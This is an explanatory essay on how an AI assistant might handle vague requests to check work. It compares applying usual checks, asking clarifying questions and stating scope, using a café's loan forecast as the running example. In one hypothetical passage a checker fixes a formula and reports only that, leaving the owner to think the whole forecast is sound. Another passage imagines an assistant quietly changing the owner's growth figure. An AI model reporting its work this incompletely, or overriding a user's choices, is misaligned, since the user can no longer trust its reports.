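# What an AI should do when asked to check work with no stated criteria

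## What a request to check something leaves out

When people ask an AI assistant to check existing work, such as a contract, a proof, a spreadsheet or a page of code, they often write only "validate this", "check this" or "is this right?" They don't say what would make the work right. An accountant or an editor can get the same kind of request but usually knows the client and the reason for the job, while an AI assistant may have only the file and the request.

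A café owner applying for a bank loan uploads a 12-month cash-flow forecast, a table of the money expected to come in and go out each month, and writes "Can you validate this?". The forecast has three faults. One total omits a row because its formula stops a line short. The owner assumes that sales will grow 8% a month, which would bring them to about 2.5 times their present level within a year (1.08¹²). And the bank wants a forecast covering 24 months. Extending the forecast makes the growth assumption look worse, because sales would reach about 6.3 times their present level (1.08²⁴), and few cafés have the seating for that.

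Finding each fault requires different information. Anyone who reads the formulas can see the missing row. The growth rate is just as visible, but a checker needs some knowledge of cafés, or the owner's past sales, to recognise it as a fault. The 24-month requirement is in the bank's instructions, which the owner has not uploaded, so nobody could learn of it from the file.

### The parts of a check

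A check has five parts, and the owner's message supplies one.

| Part | What it is | In the café's case |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The thing to check | The uploaded forecast |
| Criteria | The standards the work must meet | Unstated: correct sums, believable assumptions, the bank's rules, or all of these |
| Method | How the checker tests the work against each criterion | Unstated: recalculating totals, comparing growth with past sales, reading the bank's instructions |
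| Coverage | The share of the work that the checker actually examines | Unstated: every cell, or a sample |
| Verdict | The result | Left to the checker |

The checker is expected to supply the verdict, and most users are happy to let the checker choose the method, but the criteria are harder to delegate. Criteria are the standards the work must meet to pass, and which ones matter depends on what the owner wants the forecast for. The rest of the check depends on the criteria, including its method and coverage. Checking the arithmetic means recalculating the totals, while checking the growth rate requires sales records, which are not in the file. A checker who has recalculated every cell has covered all the arithmetic but none of the assumptions behind it.

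Even the work to be checked is unclear, since "this" could mean the sheet on the screen, the whole workbook, or the loan application that the forecast belongs to. The larger gap is the missing criteria. "The forecast is valid" is incomplete without a standard, in roughly the way that "the café is bigger" is incomplete without something to compare the café to.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether work meets its specification, the statement of what it must do, while validation means checking whether the work serves its intended purpose. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. Work can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if a shop's specification describes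 the wrong discount, a program that computes that discount correctly passes verification but fails validation.

The café's missing row falls under verification, if we assume an unwritten specification that a total should include all its rows. The growth rate falls under validation, because the bank will use the forecast to judge whether the café can repay, and it cannot judge that from sales the café will never make. The 24 months could fall under either. The bank wrote the rule, so it would see a forecast of the wrong length as failing a specification. An assistant that has never seen the rule would consider the length only if it asked whether the document will serve its purpose, which is a question of validation.

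There is little reason to think that users who type "validate" mean validation in the engineer's sense. In spreadsheet programs, "data validation" rejects entries outside an allowed range. Web developers "validate" a page by testing it against the rules of its markup language. Both are verification in Boehm's terms. In everyday speech, the word can also be a request for approval. Even researchers who count such requests don't keep verification and validation separate. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) introduced a category of conversation that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls "validation", and defines it as "Work verification and improvement".

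### How common such requests are

That category comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Claude sorts the conversations into five patterns, including "validation". In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task. In a "feedback loop", the user keeps relaying results, typically error messages, until the task succeeds. "Task iteration" means refining a piece of work together, and "learning" means asking for explanations.

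The March 2026 edition, part of Anthropic's *Economic Research*, draws on a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer product, and reports a small rise in validation since the previous November. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which transcribes the edition's tables, dates the sample to 5–12 February and puts validation at 4.4% of conversations among people who had signed up within the past six months and 5.6% among longer-standing users. That is about one conversation in twenty overall, or some 50,000 in the sample. Validation was the smallest of the five patterns in both groups. Directive conversations, the largest, made up 38.1% among the newer users and 29.4% among the others.

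The main text of the June 2026 edition gives no newer share for validation, but in it Anthropic does measure how much each kind of request leaves to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations score lowest, and work that involves choosing among many possibilities, such as building apps or presentations, scores highest. A check can fall at either end of the scale. Confirming that a total includes all its rows is a calculation, while deciding whether 8% a month is believable takes judgment. The café owner's four-word request could mean either or both.

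Although checking is the main purpose of about one in twenty conversations, that figure is a poor measure of how often people ask for a check without giving criteria. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* illustrates validation with a user who has written a database query to find duplicate customer records and wants to know whether the logic is correct and what could be better. That user has given the checker a criterion by saying what the query is for. In the paper's early sample, validation was almost entirely about translations, where the original text supplies much of the standard. The category therefore includes many requests that are better specified than the café owner's. It also misses some that are no better specified, because each conversation gets a single label. If a user spends an hour drafting a letter with Claude and then writes "is this right?", the conversation would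 probably count as task iteration.

### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

A request is ambiguous when its words can be read in more than one way. "Check the March figures" is ambiguous if the workbook has one March column for the forecast and another for actual sales. A request is underspecified when it leaves out information the assistant needs to do what the user intends. "Check that this meets the bank's requirements" has only one sensible reading, but an assistant that has never seen the requirements cannot do it.

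"Can you validate this?" is ambiguous and also leaves out the criteria, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Suppose the assistant asks what the owner means, and the owner replies, "I mean, will the bank accept it?" The request is no longer ambiguous, but the assistant still does not know that the bank wants 24 months.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two ideas and defines underspecification exactly. It describes a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, the rules that connect them, and one target variable whose value the solver must find. The problem is underspecified if the known facts leave more than one possible value for the target. Its degree, k, is the size of the smallest set of further facts that would settle the target's value, however those facts turn out.

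The paper's example is a guessing game in which the player knows that an animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. To be sure of telling all four apart, the player needs three more facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers), so k is 3. But if the animal is the shark, knowing that it has gills is enough, because that rules out the other three.

Checks are lopsided in a similar way. Say that the forecast is ready for the bank only if it meets every one of n criteria:

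ready = C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ

Work is ready only if it meets every criterion, so an assistant that finds the missing row can truthfully answer "not ready" without learning anything more about the loan. The question is hardest to answer after the owner has fixed the row and asked again, because a "yes" then depends on criteria that nobody has listed.

The formal definition captures only part of the café's problem. In four of the five subject areas that Huang and colleagues test models in, the facts a model may ask for come from a fixed list. The café owner's assistant has no such list, so it has to work out that a lender might have a rule about length before it can ask what the rule is. The fifth area, a game of twenty questions in which the model makes up its own questions, is closer to the assistant's situation.

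### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A checker who passes defective work, such as the forecast with its 8% growth intact, commits a false acceptance. Faulting sound work is a false rejection. An example is marking the forecast down for leaving out depreciation, the gradual loss in value of things like the espresso machine. A cash-flow forecast rightly omits depreciation because it moves no cash.

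The two errors harm the owner in different ways. After a false acceptance, the bank may refuse the loan, or it may grant one that the café cannot repay. A false rejection wastes an evening, and it can do lasting damage if the owner "corrects" a sheet that was already correct. Checkers can usually make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. A checker that flags everything even slightly doubtful will let little bad work through, but it will also flag a good deal of sound work.

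Neither term means anything until somebody sets the criteria. Once the owner has added the missing row, the forecast's arithmetic is sound, but it is defective as a loan document. Calling it "valid" is then correct by the first standard and a false acceptance by the second, and nothing in the spreadsheet shows which standard the owner had in mind.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the check was a good one, since a checker can be right by luck. Huang and colleagues score a model's final answer separately from whether it had gathered enough information to settle that answer. Their reason is that on MediQ, an earlier test built on medical cases, a mid-sized model answered correctly roughly 60–70% of the time from the incomplete opening information alone.

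A checker can also go wrong without saying anything false. A checker who tests only the formulas might find the missing row, repair it, and report, "I found one error in the totals and fixed it. The formulas are now correct." But the owner asked whether the forecast was valid, and will reasonably take this report as the answer. The forecast then goes to the bank with sales multiplying two and a half times and half the required months missing. The same report would have been a good one if the owner had asked only about the formulas.

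There are three main positions on what an assistant should do with such a request. The first is that it should apply the usual checks, the ones competent people in the field make on that kind of work without being told, and not delay the user with questions. The second is that it should start by asking a clarifying question, to settle what the request means or fill in what it lacks, because only the user knows what the work is for. The third is that it should check the work and then give the user a scope statement that lists what it checked, the criteria and method it used, and what it left unchecked.

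## The case for applying the usual checks without asking

An assistant that starts checking without asking assumes that the work itself supplies most of the standards for judging it. The philosopher Peter Geach's argument in *Good and Evil* (1956) supports something close to this. Geach held that the standard for "good" depends on the noun it describes. "Big" works similarly, since a flea can be big for a flea without being a big animal. If one person can see only that a distant object is red, and another only that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not combine what they know in this way to learn that it is a good car, because nobody can tell that a thing is good without knowing what it is.

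"Valid" seems to work the same way, since a valid passport and a valid proof have very little in common. Anyone who knows what a cash-flow forecast is knows that each total should include all its rows and that March's closing balance should be April's opening balance. The café owner didn't mention either standard and would be surprised if that were necessary.

Geach also thought that some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", are too empty to supply a standard. "Spreadsheet" is not much better. Calling the owner's file a spreadsheet gives the checker a reason to test the formulas, and calling it a cash-flow forecast adds a reason to check the balances and the timing of payments. Only "a cash-flow forecast for a bank loan" gives the checker a reason to judge the growth rate as a lender would and to apply the lender's own rules. The argument is therefore stronger when the description is more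 specific, and an assistant that checks the file only as a spreadsheet will miss the faults that matter most.

British sales law makes a similar distinction. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, goods sold by a business must be of satisfactory quality, which normally includes being fit for the usual purposes of such goods. The buyer doesn't have to ask for this, so someone buying a bucket need not specify that it should hold water. The seller is responsible for a special purpose, such as carrying acid, only if the buyer makes it known, "expressly or by implication". In the café's case, correct totals are an ordinary requirement. The bank's 24 months are more like a special purpose, though a row labelled "loan repayments" may be enough to make that purpose known by implication.

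A second argument is that people often ask an expert to check something because they can't do it themselves, so they may not be able to specify which checks they need. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after paying for them, such as car repairs. The mechanic who does the repair usually also decides what needs repairing, because the driver doesn't know.

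Asking the café owner "What would you like me to check?" could make the check worse. It relies on the owner to identify the likely problems, which is what they wanted the assistant to do. The owner might well answer "the formulas", because people expect spreadsheet errors there. The assistant would then follow that instruction and skip the growth rate.

### The method, applied to the café

The assistant first identifies the type of work and its purpose. It then lists the usual checks, ranks them by the harm a missed fault would cause, runs them, and reports the results.

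Misidentifying the kind of work in the first step can cause both a false rejection and a false acceptance. An assistant that mistakes the café's cash-flow forecast for a profit forecast will wrongly fault it for leaving out depreciation. It may also wrongly accept a sale recorded in March when the customer pays in May, because a profit forecast would count the sale in March. The file usually contains clues to its purpose. If the owner's sheet has a row for loan repayments starting in month three, the most likely reader is a lender, and the assistant should check what a lender would care about.

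The list and the ranking might then look like this:

| Check, most harmful fault first | Harm if the assistant misses a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the assumptions believable? | The café borrows more than it can repay | 8% growth a month looks far too high |
| Does the forecast meet the lender's rules? | The bank rejects or delays the application | Not run, because the rules are not in the file |
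| Do totals include all their rows? | Slight if the missing row is a subscription, serious if it is the rent | One total stops a line short |
| Do balances carry forward? | Every later month is wrong | No fault found |
| Are labels and units consistent? | The reader is briefly confused | No fault found |

The assistant can test the growth rate without any sales records by comparing it with the café's seating capacity. If the café now fills 60% of its seats and prices stay the same, sales can grow by a factor of about 1.67 before every seat is full. At 8% a month, that happens in the seventh month (1.08⁷ ≈ 1.71). The 60% is a guess that the owner can easily replace with the true figure, but the forecast fails at any plausible figure.

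The AI need not work in the order of the ranking. It makes sense to recalculate the totals first, because a judgment about growth may depend on them, and still put the growth rate at the top of the report. A long list with no ranking is risky because the owner may stop reading after nine remarks about labels and miss the one about sales.

The method works least well for the 24 months. A checker who knows about lending can tell the owner to look up the bank's rule on length, but if nothing in the file suggests a loan, the checker may never list that rule.

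### Where the usual checks come from

Many professions have written their usual checks down. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre in California that builds robotic spacecraft, Robert Van Buren and Mary Fran Buehler divided editing into nine types in *The Levels of Edit* (second edition, 1980) and packaged the types into five levels. The lightest, level 5, has only a coordination edit, which steers the manuscript through production, and a policy edit, which applies the laboratory's own rules. Each heavier level keeps everything below it and adds more:

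- **Level 4** adds an integrity edit, to make sure for example that every figure the text mentions exists, and a screening edit for basic faults of language.
- **Level 3** adds copy clarification, which makes the manuscript unambiguous to whoever typesets it, and a format edit.
- **Level 2** adds mechanical style, such as consistent capitals and abbreviations, and a full language edit.
- **Level 1** adds a substantive edit of the content and its organisation.

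An author at the laboratory who wrote only "please edit this" could count on the two types of edit in level 5, whatever the manuscript. That supports the view that some criteria don't need to be requested. But the scheme only narrowed the question to five levels, and somebody still had to choose one based on time and money as well as the text.

An AI assistant has less reason than a human editor to worry about checking too thoroughly. A human editor who does a substantive edit nobody wanted has wasted days of paid work. An assistant can often run all the usual checks in minutes, and a check, unlike an edit, doesn't change the work. The main drawback of checking too much is the time the owner spends reading the results.

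A list may not help. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested this in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995). Sixteen teams of three graduate students in computer science looked for faults in two requirements documents, which state what a piece of software must do. One described a water-level monitoring system and had 42 known faults, and the other described a car's cruise control and had 26. The students first read alone, then met as a team to pool their findings.

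The experiment compared three ways of reading. "Ad hoc" readers relied on their own judgment. Checklist readers had a list of questions covering many kinds of fault. Scenario readers each had a procedure for finding one class of fault. One member of the team looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

Scenario teams found roughly 35% more faults than teams using either of the other methods, while checklist readers did no better than those with no list. Scenario readers were also no worse than the others at finding faults outside their assigned class, which partly answers the worry that a guided checker will see only what the guide describes. The team meetings produced no net gain, because teams found new faults there but lost about as many that individual members had found and failed to pass on.

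An assistant that writes out the usual checks and then reads the forecast once with the list in mind may therefore achieve very little. Each check needs a procedure. For example, "Are the totals right?" becomes "For each total, list the rows its formula includes and compare them with the rows above it." An assistant can also make a separate pass for each class of fault and merge the results, as long as it drops nothing when merging. The experiment doesn't show which part of the method helped, because scenario readers had both a procedure and a narrower job than everyone else.

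Scenarios have not shown this advantage every time the experiment was repeated. Porter and Votta (1998) repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, and again found that scenarios beat both alternatives and that checklists were no better than ad hoc reading. Pierfrancesco Fusaro, Filippo Lanubile and Giuseppe Visaggio (1997) repeated it with students in Italy and found no reliable difference between the methods. The evidence for scenarios is decent but not settled. The evidence on plain checklists is more consistent, since none of the three experiments found that they beat having no list.

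### Issue lists and several answers at once

An AI system can do the same by working from a taxonomy of issues, a sorted list of the ways that kind of work goes wrong. For spreadsheets, Raymond Panko and Richard Halverson (1996) divided the errors that make the numbers wrong into mechanical errors, such as typing a wrong number or pointing a formula at the wrong cells; logic errors, where the formula itself is mistaken; and omissions, where something that belongs in the model is missing.

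The café's short total is a mechanical error, and the missing 12 months are an omission. The 8% doesn't fit neatly into any category, because the owner typed the intended number and the formulas use it correctly. An assistant that followed only this taxonomy could complete every item and still miss the 8%, which is the forecast's most dangerous fault. It would need a second list of checks, drawn from lending rather than spreadsheets.

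There is some direct evidence that specific questions help a model review. In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah studied whether language models could help review scientific papers, mainly using GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. In pilot tests, asking a model something specific, such as whether the paper contained errors, worked better than asking it to write a review. They then wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. It also correctly answered closed questions from a conference's checklist for authors in 86.6% of 119 question-paper pairs.

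The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, since confirming that a paper reports something is easier than finding a flaw in a proof. Current models would do better at both. But the pilot result suggests that how the assistant treats the owner's request matters. "Can you validate this?" resembles the vague instruction that did worse. An assistant that applies the usual checks turns the request into a dozen specific questions before reading any cells, as Liu and Shah did by hand.

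Another technique is to answer under several readings at once. Sewon Min and colleagues set this task in *AmbigQA* (2020). A system has to find every plausible answer to a question and, for each one, rewrite the question so that only that answer fits. If asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, it should give one date for the London premiere and another for the general release. Min and colleagues took their questions from Google searches and found that more than half were ambiguous, often in ways that became clear only after someone looked up the answer.

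For the café, such an answer might read: "The arithmetic needs one correction. As a plan for the business, the forecast depends on growth that the café probably can't achieve. As a loan document, it may also be too short, so you may want to compare it with the bank's instructions." The owner gets something useful whichever purpose they had in mind, and doesn't have to wait for it.

Giving a verdict for each possible reading of the request works best when the readings differ only in their criteria, because five criteria need only five lines. Other uncertainties multiply the number of lines. If the assistant is also unsure which of two sheets the owner means and whether the owner wants corrections or only comments, the five lines could become twenty. Few owners would want to read that many verdicts, so the assistant would have to guess or ask.

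### OpenAI's rules for incomplete requests

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) asks the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The assistant should first try to fill gaps from context, files or the web, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should usually "take a stab" at the request and say what further information would help. It may also ask questions while it works, so the user isn't kept waiting.

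The trade-off can be written as an inequality, although OpenAI does not do so. Let p be the chance that the assumption is wrong, L the cost to the user if it is, and q the cost of answering a question. Guessing is better when

p × L < q

Suppose that answering a question takes the owner two minutes, and that a wrong assumption nobody notices wastes three hours. Then the assistant should ask whenever it is more than about 1% likely to be wrong, which is nearly always. If the assistant instead states its assumption, and the owner can correct a wrong one in five minutes, it should guess unless it is more than 40% likely to be wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why OpenAI pairs guessing with stating assumptions, since a wrong assumption wastes much less time when the owner can see and correct it.

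OpenAI's examples fit this pattern. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and note that it can cover another Rochester instead, because the user will spot a wrong guess at once. But if a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should ask what name is on the label. The user may be unable to spot a wrong guess and could be harmed by it.

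OpenAI wants the assistant to ask a question in two more cases, for other reasons. A Valentine's card for the user's husband depends on details that only the user knows, and a generic card would be of little use. Someone who asks for the Giants' roster could mean any of three teams in two sports, so the assistant should ask which one or cover all three, unless it already knows that the user follows one of them.

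The café owner's request is a mix of both kinds. If the assistant stated a wrong guess about the purpose ("I've assumed this is for a loan application"), the owner would quickly notice. The bank's instructions are more like the details of the marriage, because the assistant can't guess them.

OpenAI also expects the assistant to infer what to do from the kind of material when the user gives no instructions. A user who pastes an error message probably wants an explanation, and one who pastes code with failing tests probably wants a fix. This applies Geach's argument in practice. OpenAI supports the expectation with a general presumption that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

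In the OpenAI example closest to a request for a check, a user asks what the assistant thinks of a haiku. The poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables, and the user hasn't mentioned syllables. One sample reply only praises the poem, and OpenAI marks it as a violation because it doesn't mention the pattern. The approved reply mentions the pattern, says that breaking it is fine in a modern haiku, suggests experimenting with it, and asks whether the poem does what the user intended.

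So the assistant should apply the usual criterion without being asked, but it need not treat every departure from it as a fault. The same approach would suit the length of the café's forecast. The assistant could write, "This covers 12 months, and some lenders want more," which tells the owner the relevant fact without claiming that the forecast breaks a rule the assistant has never read.

Another of OpenAI's examples limits what the assistant may do about a fault it finds. A user asks it to add type annotations, which label the kind of data each variable holds, to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug: it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. In a chat, the assistant should add the annotations, leave the bug alone and point it out. By that standard, an assistant asked only to validate the forecast should report the short total rather than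 fix it without saying so. If the output goes straight into another program, the assistant should leave the bug alone and add no comment. It should also proceed despite some ambiguity, because there may be nobody to answer a question.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec's defaults as the assistant's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. One reason it gives for having defaults is that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer.

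A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values. One of them, care, includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most usual checks come from professional norms, so the revision supports this approach more firmly than a general instruction to be helpful would.

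The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged that they differ little in practice. On Mowshowitz's reading, the assistant should cover every interpretation of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification when needed. In the new text, OpenAI also warns against relying too heavily on inferred purposes. It writes that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants puts its own judgment in place of that person's. An assistant would be doing this if it lowered the café's growth rate to 2% because a bank would find that easier to believe. It can tell the owner that 8% looks too high, but it should let the owner decide whether to change the number.

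## The case for asking what to check first

When the café owner writes "Can you validate this?", the file doesn't show who will read the forecast or how much depends on it. The owner knows both, which is a reason for the AI to ask before checking. The forecast could be for a bank, for a friend who is thinking of buying half the business, or only for the owner, who wants to know whether the café can afford another barista. The bank will want 24 months and will look at the repayments. The friend will care about profit, which a cash-flow forecast doesn't show, so the most useful advice might be that the owner needs a different document. For the barista decision, the figure that matters is the lowest balance in any month after adding the extra wage.

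If an assistant guesses wrong about who will read the work, its careful checking can be wasted. It can also do harm, because a thorough report is reassuring. Suppose the assistant assumes that the café owner is planning a hire, tests the lowest balance at several levels of sales, and reports at length that the café stays solvent. The owner concludes that the forecast is ready and sends it to the bank, though it is 12 months too short. A quick look at the formulas might have served the owner better, because it would have left them with some doubt and perhaps a reason to reread the bank's instructions.

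People can often say what their work is for even when they can't say which checks it needs. The objection that people ask for a check because they can't do it themselves therefore applies to asking for a list of criteria, but not to asking about the purpose. A driver who has no idea what is wrong with a car can still tell the mechanic that it has to tow a caravan over the Alps on Friday.

Vague wording in the request adds to the problem. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for well-specified tasks given to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long jobs with software tools. They either deleted a detail or replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Vague phrases could be especially troublesome because they often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deleted detail might prompt an agent to notice the gap. "Validate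 this" is vague in the same way, and it reads like a complete instruction.

### The value of information

Decision theorists' standard measure of whether a question is worth asking is the value of information, which is how much better you can expect to do by deciding after you learn the answer instead of deciding now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966) developed the idea. Information that wouldn't change your decision has no value, however much uncertainty it removes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the wood is probably worth more.

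*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software assistants. In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

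Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose that opening the calendar scores 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, asking scores 0.8 if the user wants it and 0.6 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.2 if the user wants it and 1 if not. With these invented scores, LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and 75%, and open the calendar when it is higher. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability before opening one.

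Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted the method to language models. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, imagines the likely answers to a question, and works out how well it could do after each answer. The value of a question q is then

VoI(q) = (expected result after the answer) − (expected result of acting now)

The model asks a question only if the expected benefit of asking outweighs the burden on the user. In one test, it played a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so a question that improved the odds by the same amount was worth ten times as much in the medical version. Across this and other tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

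### A rule for the café

Once someone has requested a check, the assistant must either guess its purpose or ask. The earlier inequality for OpenAI's trade-off covers the same choice, but here p is the probability that the assistant's best guess about the purpose is right, rather than wrong. L is again the harm from a wrong guess, and c is the burden of asking a question. This assumes that the answer settles the matter.

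Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and asking costs c whatever the answer turns out to be, so the assistant should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

As an invented example, suppose a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes of the café owner's time and a question takes 5. If the assistant is 70% sure that the forecast is for a bank, guessing wastes an average of 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes, so it should ask. If it is 90% sure, guessing wastes an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes, so it should proceed. The two options are equal when p = 1 − c/L, where p is the assistant's confidence, c is the time a question takes and L is the time a wrong guess wastes. Here, that is about 83%.

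The result depends heavily on L, and L depends on whether the owner notices the mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing the user's correction. The assistant asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct a wrong answer, because it often learned as much from a correction as it would have from an answer to its question.

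Users are less likely to correct a wrong guess when the task is a check. Someone who asks about a film and gets an answer about the wrong one will notice at once. A café owner who reads "I found one error in the totals and fixed it" has no reason to suspect that the assistant misunderstood the purpose of the check, and may find out only when the bank writes back. Thirty minutes is then far too low a value for L. Stating the guess would bring L back down, as in the earlier example, so the case for asking is strongest where a wrong guess would stay hidden.

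### Running both checks instead

Anyone who favours the usual checks will point out a third option besides the two considered so far. If the forecast is probably for a bank and otherwise for the owner's own planning, the assistant can check it for both purposes. Suppose this takes the owner 3 extra minutes, mostly to read the second set of results.

| Chance that the best guess is right | Guess | Ask | Run both checks |
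|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 90% | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |

At 70%, running both checks beats asking and guessing. At 90% it ties with guessing, and asking comes last.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose among the same three options. Asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the model could guess that the user meant the men's team, give the numbers for both teams, or ask which team the user meant. Each conversation was scored by its accuracy, minus a penalty of α for each question and β for each word of the final answer. If covering both teams adds m words and improves expected accuracy by δ, it scores higher than a single guess when βm < δ. Likewise, a question that improves expected accuracy by δ scores higher than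 a guess when α < δ. The best choice depends on the setting, because a second answer is easy to skip on a desktop screen but tiresome when a voice assistant reads it aloud.

This is a strong reply, and for many requests it is enough. It fails when the owner has a purpose the assistant didn't think of. If s is the chance that neither check fits, running both takes 3 + 30s minutes on average. That is longer than the 5 minutes needed for a question when s is above about 7%. The case of the friend buying half the business could easily be that likely on its own.

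It also fails when a check needs something only the owner has, such as the bank's rule on length. The AI might learn the rule by asking the owner, but it won't learn it by checking more.

### What a question costs

The five minutes in the example stand for several drawbacks of asking. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust. The interruption includes the time the owner needs to get back to what they were doing. If the owner sends the forecast at eleven at night and goes to bed, a question that takes seconds to answer delays the check until morning. The assistant can lose less time by recalculating the totals while it waits, since the sums must be correct whatever the forecast is for.

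People lose the most trust in an assistant when it asks questions it could have answered itself. If the first row of a spreadsheet is "coffee and cakes", asking what the business sells suggests that the assistant hasn't opened the file.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this burden. Their measure adds one point for every question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. To test the measure, they had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and say which was more tiring. A score for how worthwhile the questions were matched the annotators' choices about 74% of the time, while question length matched them 57% of the time, little better than chance. Two annotators are not many, but the result suggests that an assistant should worry more about asking something pointless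 than about adding a few words of explanation.

The first question also tends to be the most useful. In customer-service tasks with simulated users, Zhang and colleagues compared agents that could ask as often as they liked with agents limited to one question. The limited agents achieved about half the improvement of the unlimited ones and placed roughly a quarter of the burden on the user.

How much a question burdens the user also depends on the user's situation, and a model can adjust if it is told about that situation. Pu and colleagues told a model either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. It made more progress on the tasks with the waiting user but gained more per question with the executive.

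### Good questions and bad ones

The rule applies only when the answer makes clear which check is right, and many answers don't. If the answer raises the chance of choosing the right check from p to r on average, asking saves (r − p)L, and the assistant should ask when that is more than c. "Is this for a lender, and do they have a template?" could bring r close to 1. "What would you like me to check?" might get the reply "everything" or "just that it's right". If that raises the chance from 70% to 75%, the question saves 1.5 minutes on average but takes 5.

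Zhang and colleagues judge a question by four tests, all of which it has to pass. The user hasn't already answered it, the assistant can't look up the answer, the task requires the answer, and the user is able to give it. Applied to the café, they sort the questions like this:

| Question | New to the conversation? | Impossible to look up? | Needed for the check? | Can the owner answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
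| Is this for a lender, and do they have a template? | Yes | Yes, unless the file shows it | Yes | Yes |
| What would you like me to check? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Have you included rent? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| How did you choose the café's name? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Asking "What would you like me to check?" leaves the owner to come up with the criteria. The owner can answer the question about the lender with facts they already have, and the assistant then turns those facts into criteria. An owner who didn't know that banks have templates may also learn this from the question and look for one.

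Strictly, this is two questions, and Pu and colleagues found that compound questions were the most common fault in what agents asked. This one is defensible because the second half matters only if the answer to the first is yes, and "Yes, I'll attach it" answers both. Also asking for the loan's size, term and interest rate and the owner's other debts would make answering it like filling in a form.

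Some evidence from real users suggests that an AI can ask fewer questions if it asks better ones. M R and colleagues trained a small language model by rewarding it for recovering details that they had removed from requests for images. They then asked 76 people to recreate a picture by describing it and answering the model's questions for as long as they liked. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained version. They also finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, and the results were closer to the original. However, each question was about 21 words longer, and the total amount of text went up. The participants also had the picture in front of them throughout, so they could always find the answer, unlike a café owner who has lost the bank's letter.

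### Looking in the file first

Reading the file takes almost none of the owner's time, so the assistant should do it before deciding whether to ask. A row labelled "loan repayments" or a tab called "for bank" might raise the assistant's confidence that the forecast is for a lender from 70% to 90%. The expected time lost to a wrong guess would then fall from 9 minutes to 3, so by the rule the question about purpose would no longer be worth asking. An agent with access to the owner's folders could also look for the bank's instructions, which might give the required length of the forecast.

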